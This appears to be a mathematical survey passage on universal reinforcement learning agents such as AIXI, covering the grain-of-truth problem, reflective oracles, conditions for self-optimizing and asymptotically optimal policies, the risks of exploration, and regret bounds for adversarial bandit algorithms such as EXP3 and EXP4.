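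Hutter suggested a weaker standard, which compares AIXI's choice in each cycle with the best choice after the same history. A wrong first move in Heaven and Hell then counts as one error rather than m lost rewards, because no action in hell is better than another. Hutter claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions tends to zero in every "relevant" environment, though he allowed for strange exceptions. Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI explores too little to become optimal in this sense in every computable environment.

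Agents that explore more, such as BayesExp, can meet a version of this standard. BayesExp alternates between AIXI's policy and phases of seeking information. But as Leike and Hutter point out, an agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap, where the best policy may be easy to find and still yield almost no reward. BayesExp even has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it can be optimal in the long run while receiving a reward of 0 forever.

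### Could AIXI learn to play minimax?

An agent that knows it faces a minimax opponent plays minimax itself. Hutter expected AIXI to learn to do this by playing the same game many times. A single game would be too short, because the only informative reward comes at the end.

In Hutter's account of how AIXI would learn chess, AIXI at first loses every game, often by making illegal moves. If an illegal move ends the game with an immediate loss, AIXI quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns which positions lose, and which positions lead to those, and starts to delay its defeats. Eventually it wins a game by luck, or guesses that checkmating the opponent might be good because being checkmated is bad. Once it knows all the rules, it works out that minimax is best.

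Hutter called this discussion informal, and later results show that it assumes AIXI will keep learning. A dogmatic prior could stop the learning partway. Suppose a loss scores 0, a draw 1/2 and a win 1, and AIXI has found a way to draw every game. If its prior assigns enough probability to endless losses after any change of style, AIXI will keep drawing, even against an opponent it could beat.

The opponent must also let the agent recover from mistakes. Repeated chess against a fixed minimax player contains no traps, because a lost game has no effect on the next one. An opponent who remembers earlier games can create a trap, for instance by punishing a single offence forever.

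Finally, the opponent has to be in the agent's class, which is easy to arrange in a small case. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes a mixture agent for repeated games in which each player has two moves. The paper keeps the calculation manageable by assuming that each possible opponent is a Markov player with two internal states, one for each move, which excludes most opponents that learn.

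### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this is enough for good predictions in a repeated game with known rules. If every player has a grain of truth and plays optimally given its beliefs, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

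The best policy against a class of opponents often lies outside that class. If two agents with such policies play each other, each faces an opponent outside the class it assumed.

The guessing game shows why. Suppose a predictor always guesses the side of the coin to which its mixture gives the higher probability. Like any deterministic predictor, it has an opponent that makes it wrong in every round. If the mixture gave that opponent's sequence of coins a positive weight w, the predictor would make at most log₂(1/w) errors, by the halving argument above. But it errs in every round, so w must be 0. If the predictor is computable, so is this opponent, and the predictor's class is therefore missing a computable opponent. AIXI's class contains every computable opponent, but only because AIXI itself is not computable. An opponent able to work out AIXI's guesses is also outside that class.

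Some small classes avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always gets more reward by defecting, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The policy π_t cooperates until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. An agent that believes its opponent uses one of these policies should cooperate until it thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This behaviour is itself one of the policies π_t, so two such agents have a grain of truth about each other. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

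If the class also contains tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best policy is no longer in the class. Several impossibility theorems show that no class with a grain of truth can have certain combinations of properties.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues constructed a large class that does contain its own best policies. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that is asked whether a randomised program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. T may itself consult the oracle.

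This could lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold p, which is 1/2 here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

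With this device, an agent can reason about an opponent that is reasoning about the agent, without an endless regress. The class contains all computable policies and the best policies for a wide range of priors over the class. No computer can implement the oracle exactly, but one version is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, though there is no general way to compute how close each one is.

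Wyeth and colleagues judge that this first version did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, because it relied on a different kind of agent. They supply the missing theorem for repeated games with known rules. Surprisingly, players with no built-in reason to randomise can, as a result, end up in equilibria that require it. In the guessing game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances, which gives the guesser no more than its guaranteed 1/2 per round.

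When the players don't know the rules, a grain of truth is not enough. An agent that plays optimally given its beliefs may avoid actions that it wrongly thinks are traps, as a dogmatic agent does. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this, they converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game.

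An equilibrium does not guarantee a good reward. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and once all the players are in hell, any policy is an equilibrium. The theorems also require every player's policy to belong to the class, so they apply only among similar agents and guarantee nothing against an opponent with more computing power than the oracle provides.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also makes the agent part of what it predicts. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, containing both the agent's policy and the environment. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts, and reflective oracles again ensure a grain of truth. Programs for universes with similar agents tend to be shorter because they can reuse code, so the prior gives those universes more weight.

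Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. This can increase their rewards when they meet agents like themselves. However, an agent's beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never takes, and the result guarantees no minimum reward against a hostile opponent.

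Researchers disagree about how much of the problem reflective oracles have solved. Wyeth and colleagues present their class as a general solution. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, acknowledge the progress but still consider finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner an open problem. The dispute seems to be more about whether a class built on an imaginary oracle counts as natural than about the theorems. In Kosoy and Pathak's alternative approach, a hypothesis describes only part of the environment and an adversary may choose the rest.

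## Which restrictions on the environment make good long-run reward possible?

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to make some mistakes before it can do well, so its long-run reward depends mostly on whether it can recover from them. In Heaven and Hell, a single mistake loses it all later reward. In OnlyOne, it can make a million mistakes and its average reward will still tend to 1, because no mistake affects later rewards.

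### Self-optimizing policies

A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per cycle converges to the best average an agent that knew the environment could get. Trying each action in turn until one gives a reward is self-optimizing for OnlyOne, but no policy is self-optimizing for Heaven and Hell. Because the definition concerns only the limit, a self-optimizing policy can earn nothing for a million cycles.

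In 2002, Hutter proved that if a class of environments has a self-optimizing policy, then π_ξ, the best policy for a mixture over the class, is also self-optimizing. So a designer who can show that such a policy exists doesn't have to construct it.

The proof adds one step to the bound that was useless for AIXI, which said that the regret of π_ξ in μ is at most G/w(μ), where G is the weighted sum of its regrets over the class. Let π′ be a self-optimizing policy. No policy has a higher weighted value than π_ξ, so none has a lower weighted regret, and therefore

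regret of π_ξ in μ ≤ G / w(μ) ≤ (1 / w(μ)) · Σ over ν of w(ν) · (regret of π′ in ν).

If we divide everything by the lifetime m, each regret of π′ tends to 0 as m grows, and so does their weighted average. The weight w(μ) is fixed, so it can't prevent this. But AIXI's class contains pairs of environments like Heaven and Hell, so the class has no self-optimizing policy and G never becomes small.

The weight does affect the speed. If π′ loses at most 0.001 per cycle in every environment, and μ has weight 1/50, the theorem allows π_ξ to lose up to 0.05 per cycle in μ.

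Hutter points out a weakness in the theorem, which is that the best policy for ξ depends on the lifetime m, so the result describes a different policy for each m. To get a single policy, Hutter discounts rewards so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. If the reward in cycle k has weight 1/k², then at cycle 1,000 about half of the remaining weight lies beyond cycle 2,000. A constant discount factor doesn't work, because the agent always looks the same distance ahead and may never find exploration worthwhile.

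### Ergodic Markov processes

Hutter's main example of a class with self-optimizing policies is the class of ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It is enough for the agent to act at random for the first k cycles, estimate the transition probabilities from what it saw, and then follow the best policy for its estimates.

An agent that lives for m cycles and explores for k of them loses at most a fraction k/m of the total reward by exploring. The errors in its estimates shrink like 1/√k, and so does the loss they cause per cycle. The two losses are roughly equal when k is about m^(2/3), and each is then about m^(−1/3). With a lifetime of a million cycles, the agent would explore for 10,000 of them, and both losses would be on the order of 1%.

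That calculation leaves out a constant, which depends on the environment and can be huge. To learn about a state, the agent must first reach it by chance. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, and every possible transition has probability at least 1/2. Hutter's argument then guarantees only that a random agent reaches a given state within nine cycles with probability at least (1/4)^9, or about 1 in 262,000, so a million cycles may be far too few.

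### Recovering from mistakes

Ryabko and Hutter looked for a condition that doesn't refer to states. They observed that after a mistake, an agent only needs to be able to get back to the same level of reward as before, not to the same state.

An environment is called recoverable if, after any history that can occur, some policy still attains the best long-run average. The long-run average here is the upper average, the highest level that the running average keeps coming back to.

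Value-stability also requires the recovery to be fast. Ryabko and Hutter explain this with two people, A and B. A takes k actions, possibly all bad, and then finds out what the environment is. B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can keep up with B from then on, except for a total loss of d(k), where d(k)/k tends to 0 as k grows (written d(k) = o(k)). A loss of 50 or of √k is therefore acceptable, but a loss of k/10 is not.

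In a stochastic environment, A may also have bad luck. The full definition therefore requires that for every k, every possible history of the first k − 1 cycles and every margin ε, A has a policy with

P(B's reward − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where both rewards are summed from cycle k to cycle k + n. B's rewards here are a fixed sequence whose average tends to the best possible one. The bounds φ(1, ε), φ(2, ε), … must have a finite sum and must not depend on the history.

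A row of slot machines shows the difference between recoverable and value-stable environments. The agent can play the machine in front of it, move one machine up the row, or move down. Moving earns no reward. Machine 0 always pays 1 and the others never pay. If moving down takes the agent back to machine 0, the agent can recover from any mistake in one cycle, and the environment is value-stable. If moving down takes it only one machine along, an agent that has gone up 1,000 times needs 1,000 cycles to return. This environment is recoverable but not value-stable.

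Ryabko and Hutter prove a theorem for each condition:

- Any countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy.
- Any countable class of recoverable environments has a policy whose running average comes arbitrarily close to the best upper average again and again, though it may fall far below it in between.

Ergodic MDPs with finitely many states, passive environments in which an agent predicts a sequence, and some POMDPs are value-stable. There are also value-stable environments that no finite POMDP can describe. An example is an infinite row of machines that each give reward with a different probability, where moving down takes the agent directly back to machine 0.

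### How the learning policy works

The proof of the first theorem constructs a policy that alternates between exploiting and exploring. If all the environments are deterministic, it works like this:

1. Put the environments in a list. Take the first one that fits the history as the working hypothesis ν_t, and act optimally for it until the average reward is within ε of the best average in ν_t.
2. Find another environment ν_e that fits the history and has a higher best average than ν_t. Act optimally for ν_e and see whether the average reward approaches that higher level.
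3. If it doesn't, ν_e is false. Cross it off and go on to the next environment with a higher best average than ν_t.
4. If it does, go back to ν_t, get within a smaller margin of its best average, and then try ν_e again.

The agent can't repeat step 4 forever with the same pair. If ν_t is true, the agent's average can't keep reaching a level above the best average in ν_t, so the percepts eventually contradict one of the pair. When they contradict ν_t, the agent adopts the first environment in the list that still fits. The true environment has a definite place in the list and no percept ever contradicts it, so after finitely many changes the agent either adopts it or is already earning the best average with a hypothesis that behaves like it.

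The agent never stops testing, because an infinite class may always contain another environment with a higher best average. The proof uses d(k) = o(k) to ensure that these tests take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. An agent that starts testing ν_e in cycle k can't reject it at the first low reward, because even if ν_e is the true environment, the agent's earlier actions may have left it up to d(k) behind. After a failed test, the agent also has to recover in the true environment. If the test and the recovery each take √k cycles, then after a million cycles they take about 2,000 cycles together, or 0.2% of the cycles so far. The policy also exploits ν_t for long enough before each test to keep the effect on the average small.

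In a stochastic environment, the agent may never see a percept that contradicts a hypothesis outright. It instead drops an environment when the probability that environment gives to the history, divided by the probability under the mixture ξ, falls below a threshold. For the true environment, this ratio almost surely stays above some positive level, but the agent doesn't know that level in advance. It therefore lowers the threshold each time it drops a working hypothesis, which can bring back the true environment if it was dropped too early.

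### Why recovery has to be fast

Ryabko and Hutter show with a counterexample that a loss proportional to k is too much. The agent has two actions, a and b, and receives only rewards. In environment ν_0, a always pays 1 and b always pays 0. In environment ν_s, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a also pays 1, but b pays 2 once two conditions hold:

- the agent has taken a at least s times
- its longest unbroken run of b's is longer than the number of times it has taken a.

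Until then, b pays 0.

An agent that knows it is in ν_s can always reach an average reward of 2. If it has taken action a 1,000 times and s is at most 1,000, it must take action b 1,001 times in a row. Recovery can therefore take about as many cycles as have already passed.

No policy is self-optimizing for the whole class. Suppose a policy achieves an average reward of 2 in every ν_s. Until b first pays 2, ν_s and ν_0 produce the same rewards, so the policy must make the same long runs of b's in ν_0 as it would in ν_s, for every s. At the end of each such run in ν_0, it has taken b more often than a, and b has never paid, so its average is below 1/2. This happens repeatedly, although always choosing a would give an average of 1.

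Value-stability is not a necessary condition. If we remove ν_0 from this class, a self-optimizing policy exists, because an agent that makes ever longer runs of b's will eventually succeed. When Ryabko and Hutter wrote, nobody had found a useful condition that was both necessary and sufficient, even for passive environments. Their theorems also require the class to be countable, as the problem of guessing an arbitrary bit sequence showed.

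### When some mistakes are permanent

Ryabko and Hutter also ask what an agent can achieve when it can't undo every mistake. They define the worst-case optimal value W* of an environment ν as the lowest long-run average that is still attainable after any possible history:

W*(ν) = lowest, over all possible histories h, of the best long-run average after h.

If there are infinitely many histories, W* may be a limit that no single history reaches. In a recoverable environment with a best long-run average, W* is that average.

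Their Theorem 6 covers any countable class of environments in which agents can recover to the level W* fast enough, in the same sense as before. For such a class, a single policy achieves a long-run average reward of at least W*(ν) with probability 1 in every environment ν. If recovery may be slow, the theorem guarantees only that the running average keeps returning to W*(ν) or higher.

In Heaven and Hell, W* is 0 in both environments, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose instead that hell has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 0.2 and one that gives 0. An agent in hell can no longer reach an average of 1, but it can still learn which button gives the higher reward, so W* is 0.2. The theorem then guarantees a long-run average reward of at least 0.2 to every agent that follows the policy.

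The guarantee can be very pessimistic because W* depends on every possible history, including histories that no sensible agent would produce. One remote trap that gives a reward of 0.2 lowers W* to 0.2, even if the trap is easy to avoid and the best average reward is 1.

### Opponents who forgive and opponents who don't

The same conditions apply to an opponent with a fixed strategy. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agent gets 0.6 per round if both players cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if only the agent defects, and 0 if only the agent cooperates. The opponent cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for some number of rounds whatever the agent does, and then cooperates again.

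| Length of the punishment | Loss after k bad rounds | Best average from the start | W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | At most 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| As many rounds as the players have already played | Up to 0.4k | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| For ever | Grows without limit | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first opponent is value-stable, the second is only recoverable, and the third is a trap. The agent loses 0.4 in each round of punishment, because its best reply is to defect, which gives it 0.2 instead of 0.6.

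An agent that knows it faces the third opponent, who never forgives a defection, can cooperate in every round. But if the opponent might instead be one who always cooperates, no policy is self-optimizing for both. The best policy against the unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, for an average reward of 1. An agent that never defects falls short of that by 0.4 per round, and an agent that defects even once falls short by 0.4 per round against the third opponent.

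If the punishment lasts only ten rounds, the agent can find out by defecting once. It gets 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 over eleven rounds instead of 6.6, and losing 3.6 reward once makes no difference to its long-run average.

### Error bounds for optimistic agents

These results don't show how long learning takes. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) proves finite-time bounds for optimistic agents. The simplest of these agents starts with a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment in which it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment. It then picks again from the environments that remain.

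The class is finite, so the contradictions eventually stop. The agent's hypothesis may still be false at that point, but the agent acts optimally because it receives exactly the reward it expected, which is at least as much as it could get in any remaining environment, including the true one.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of cycles in which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best still possible. With N environments and a constant discount factor γ, this number is at most

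(N − 1) · ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

The agent can fall short by more than ε only shortly before a contradiction, because discounting makes losses further in the future too small to matter. With N environments in the class, there are at most N − 1 contradictions. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each contradiction accounts for at most 46 cycles with such a shortfall, so a class of 100 environments allows at most about 4,560 such cycles.

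In general, no agent can avoid a bound proportional to N, as OnlyOne shows, but some classes have a structure that allows a smaller bound. Sunehag and Hutter build environments out of laws, each of which predicts only some features of the next percept. For example, 20 lamps that are each always on or always off give 2^20 possible environments, over a million, but only 40 laws, two for each lamp. A wrong prediction rules out a law and every environment that contains it. The bound then depends on the number of laws, and in this example it falls from about 48 million bad cycles to about 920.

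For stochastic environments, the agent drops any environment that assigns the history a probability below z times the highest assigned by any environment in the class. If the class has N environments, then with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1) the agent never drops the true one and eventually comes within any chosen ε of optimal.

Optimism also directs exploration. Suppose an agent knows that one option is worth between 0 and 0.3, and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty would try the first, though it can't be the better one. An optimistic agent would ignore the first option, but it would try a third worth between 0.2 and 0.85, because that one might be the best.

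Where traps exist, these error bounds can be misleading. Suppose an optimistic agent doesn't know whether its opponent cooperates unconditionally or never forgives a defection. It starts by defecting, because defecting against an unconditional cooperator would earn the most. If the opponent is the unforgiving one, Sunehag and Hutter count this as a single error, since defecting forever is then the best the agent can still do. Yet it earns 0.4 less per round from then on than if it had always cooperated. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent can even achieve "subsequent optimality" by destroying itself.

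They suggest a more cautious variant that first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment of its class, and is optimistic only about the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent would never defect and would get 0.6 against either opponent. In Heaven and Hell, it would have to rule out both actions.

### Optimal from here on

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best future value still attainable and the value of its own policy tends to 0. After history h_t, this gap is

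V_best(h_t) − V(π, ν | h_t),

where both values are discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In strong asymptotic optimality the gap itself tends to 0 with probability 1, and in weak asymptotic optimality only its average over time has to.

A self-optimizing agent must do as well in the long run as if it had known the environment from the start, while an asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as it can from where it is. In hell every policy is equally good, so an agent there is already doing as well as it can. This makes asymptotic optimality possible in the class of all computable environments, which has no self-optimizing policy.

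Good long-run reward still requires a lot of exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses an example to explain why a Bayesian agent like AIXI may stop exploring too soon. Action 0 always gives reward 1/2. Action 1 gives reward 0 until some unknown time and reward 1 forever after, though that time may never come. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving reward 1, and 1/4 to it doing so from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 in cycle 100 and gets reward 0, its probability that action 1 will never give reward 1 rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops trying action 1 and will not discover if it starts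 to give reward 1 in cycle 200.

Exploring randomly at a decreasing rate isn't enough either, because some features of an environment may appear more and more rarely. Thompson sampling and BayesExp are both weakly asymptotically optimal. *Kim and Lee* mention a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

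*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that a randomising agent called Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality. The more Inq expects to learn from a stretch of exploration, the more likely it is to explore. The proof works only for agents that always look a limited distance ahead, and it remained open whether a more far-sighted agent could do the same.

Kim and Lee show that an agent can be almost optimal in this sense and still learn badly from another agent's experience. They call a policy "self-optimizing" if it becomes optimal when it learns from a history that another policy produced. AIXI does this whenever any policy can. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the reward that will follow each action instead of modelling the environment. It comes within any chosen ε of strong asymptotic optimality when it learns from its own actions, provided its class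 of predictors contains the true one. But if it learns from a player who presses buttons at random, it will assign a value of about 0.5 to an action that is worth 1 when followed by the right button and 0 otherwise. It may then prefer an action that is worth 0.6.

### What exploration risks

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploration seriously harms an asymptotically optimal agent when the environment is dangerous. They assume that the agent's expected future reward in the true environment never approaches what it would get by receiving the maximum reward forever, since an agent with such prospects could stop exploring. Under this assumption, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

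The proof starts by showing that such an agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries some plan in it nine times and then never again. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the tenth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has no evidence against this environment, and if it were the true one, the agent would miss that reward. To be optimal in every computable environment, the agent must therefore try the plan a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on without end.

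If each try has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent can survive indefinitely only if opportunities for destruction stop arising. Cohen and colleagues count the end of these opportunities as incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its other abilities too. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because the opportunities may continue as long as they don't make up a steady share of the agent's time.

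One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let a person fly, and was bothered by never being able to find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would sooner or later defect against the opponent who never forgives. Cohen and colleagues remark that, given these examples, it looks quite reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

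An agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control, provided that it looks a limited distance ahead and that its classes of possible environments and mentors include the true ones. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment in a 10 × 10 grid with traps, averaged over 20 runs. Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. The method depends on finding a mentor who can be trusted not to explore recklessly.

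## What does low regret promise against an adversary?

Most of the guarantees so far require a class of environments that contains the true one, and an agent facing an unknown opponent may have no such class. It can still get a guarantee if its benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight, given the rewards the adversary actually set, rather than the best policy for the true environment. This benchmark is lower, but the guarantee requires no assumption about where the rewards come from.

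### The adversarial bandit problem

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) studies an agent that chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. Before the first round, an adversary sets a reward x_i(t) between 0 and 1 for every action i and every round t. After each choice, the agent sees only the chosen action's reward. One application is routing data through a network, where how well each route performs may change in ways that fit no simple probability model.

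The agent's expected regret is

max over i of [x_i(1) + … + x_i(T)] − E[total reward of the agent].

Auer and colleagues call this "weak regret" because the benchmark has to use the same action in every round. The best sequence of actions would be too strong a benchmark. In the bit-prediction problem, for example, the best sequence of guesses is always right, but no agent can guarantee that more than half of its guesses will be right.

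The agent also has to randomise. If it were deterministic, an adversary who knew its rule could assign a reward of 0 to the action it was about to pick and 1 to all the others. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the agent would earn nothing. It would have picked at least one action no more than 1,000 times, so always picking that action would have earned at least 9,000.

### How EXP3 works

EXP3 is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a weight w_i for each action, starting at 1, and has one parameter γ between 0 and 1. In each round it does the following:

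1. Calculate the probabilities p_i = (1 − γ) · w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K) + γ/K.
2. Draw an action from these probabilities and receive its reward x.
3. Estimate the reward of the chosen action as x/p_i and the reward of every other action as 0.
4. Multiply the weight of the chosen action by exp(γ/K · x/p_i).

Dividing by p_i makes up for the rounds in which the agent didn't try the action. If an action gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent chooses it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. So the estimates are correct on average, whatever rewards the adversary has chosen.

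The term γ/K keeps every probability above a minimum. Without it, the agent could abandon an action that starts badly and never notice that it has improved. The minimum also limits the estimates, so a single reward can multiply a weight by at most e ≈ 2.72.

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, Auer and colleagues recommend a γ of about 0.037. If the first action the agent tries gives a reward of 1, the action's estimated reward is 10, its weight rises from 1 to 1.037, and its probability rises from 0.100 to 0.103. Because the probabilities change this slowly, it is hard for an adversary to mislead the agent with a few rewards.

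### Upper and lower bounds

The proof of the upper bound follows the sum of the weights. The sum can only grow quickly if the agent is collecting reward. At the end, it must be at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is large if that action has paid well. Putting the two facts together gives

expected regret ≤ (e − 1) · γ · G + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the total reward of the best action. A larger γ means more exploration and cruder updates, which increases the first term. A smaller γ means slower learning, which increases the second. With γ = 0.037 and G at its maximum of 10,000, each term is about 629, so the expected regret is at most about 1,260, or 0.126 per round.

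In general, the bound is 2.63 · √(TK ln K). After 100 times as many rounds, the regret per round falls to a tenth.

To prove a lower bound, Auer and colleagues pick one action at random and give it a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, while the others give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. If ε is small enough, no agent can reliably find the better action in T rounds. Every agent therefore has an expected regret of at least (1/20) · √(KT) for some choice of rewards, provided that T is at least K. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 16. A more exact inequality in the proof gives 64, with ε ≈ 0.014.

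Ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(ln K). In 2002 it was not known whether that factor was necessary, and later algorithms removed it.

### Expert advice

The benchmark can also be the best of N experts. An expert is any rule that recommends a probability for each action in each round, so it could be a complicated learning algorithm. Auer and colleagues adapt EXP3 into EXP4 by putting the weights on experts instead of actions. EXP4 averages the experts' recommendations using these weights, adds some exploration and draws an action. It then credits each expert in proportion to the probability the expert recommended for that action.

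Each reward gives EXP4 evidence about many experts at once, so its regret is at most about 2.63 · √(TK ln N), provided that one of the experts always recommends all actions equally. With a million experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 3,080. If the agent instead treated each expert as a separate arm, the bound would be about 970,000, which is useless.

These are the guarantees for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds:

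| Benchmark | Algorithm | Regret is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Best single action | EXP3 | 1,260 in expectation |
| Best single action | EXP3.P | 7,700 with probability 99% |
| Best of a million experts | EXP4 | 3,080 in expectation |
| Best sequence that changes action once | EXP3.S | 4,200 in expectation |

The guarantee in the second row is much weaker because EXP3's estimates vary widely, so its regret in a single run can be far above the average. EXP3.P reduces this risk by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. Over a million rounds, this improves the guarantee to a regret of at most about 8% of the maximum reward, with 99% probability.

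### Low regret with low reward

A regret bound guarantees a good reward only if the benchmark is good. If the best action's total reward is 9,000, EXP3's expected reward is at least 7,740. If the best action's total is only 500, the bound doesn't guarantee any reward.

The benchmark can also be low when plenty of reward is available. Suppose an agent guesses bits and the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each constant guess is right half the time, so an agent that tosses a coin has no expected regret, although it could get every bit right by following the obvious pattern. Adding an expert that alternates its guesses would fix this, but the designer would have to know to include it.

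In a repeated zero-sum game, low regret guarantees a minimum reward. In the earlier game with simultaneous moves, the agent can secure an expected 1.6 per round by playing A with probability 0.2 and B otherwise. Against any sequence of opponent moves, always playing the better of A and B earns at least as much as this mixture, and so averages at least 1.6 per round. Rewards in this game go up to 4, so EXP3's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 1,235. Its expected average reward is therefore at least about 1.48.

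EXP3 achieves this without access to the game's reward table or the opponent's moves. It can also do much better against a weak opponent. If the opponent always goes right, A gives a reward of 4 every time and EXP3 averages at least 3.88, while the maximin mixture still averages 1.6. Auer and colleagues state that their bounds also hold if the opponent sees the agent's past actions, but they leave the details of the proof to the reader.

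### When the environment reacts

Regret compares the agent's reward with a benchmark for each action y, which adds up the reward y would have earned in each round after the agent's actual history. Arora and colleagues point out that if the adversary reacts to past actions, this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary responds to the agent's real actions even though the agent is supposed to have played y in every round.

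The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows the problem. In each round, the agent gets 0.6 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if only it defects and 0 if only it cooperates. Its partner now plays tit-for-tat.

An agent that always defects gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later round, because its partner defects from the second round on. It has no ordinary regret, since cooperating with a defecting partner would have given it 0. If the agent always cooperates, so does its partner, and the agent gets 0.6 in every round. Defecting would have given it 1 in every round, so its ordinary regret is large, even though its reward from the second round on is three times what the defecting agent gets.

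Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent with what it would have earned by playing y from the beginning, including the effect on the adversary:

policy regret = max over y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ r_t(a_1, …, a_t)].

Here r_t is the reward in round t as a function of all the agent's actions so far. If the adversary doesn't react, the two kinds of regret are the same. Against tit-for-tat, they rank the two policies in opposite orders:

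| Policy over 10,000 rounds | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2,000.8 | 0 | 3,999.2 |
| Always cooperate | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) considers whether an agent with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. The second row shows that it need not.

No agent can keep both low against tit-for-tat. Each time the agent cooperates, it adds at least 0.2 to its regret relative to defecting. With two actions, EXP3's ordinary regret over 10,000 rounds is guaranteed to be at most about 309, so it can cooperate in only about 1,540 rounds on average. The guarantee therefore limits its expected total reward to about 2,930, less than half of what constant cooperation would bring.

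An algorithm can even lower its ordinary regret by reducing the reward of the actions it is compared with. Arora and colleagues describe an agent that finds an action after which every action gives zero reward, and then keeps repeating that action. Its regret stops growing even though it has learned nothing useful.

### Policy regret and memory

Policy regret is a better measure, but no agent can keep it low against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with a version of Heaven and Hell. They pick an action y that the agent takes in the first round with some probability p > 0. If the agent takes y in that round, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1. The agent's expected total reward is about pT lower than if it had repeated any other action, so its policy regret grows in proportion to T. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions give the same reward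 after the first round.

This gets worse if only the agent's least likely first action leads to heaven. With 10 actions, the agent then gets there at most one time in ten, so its policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 9,000 or more.

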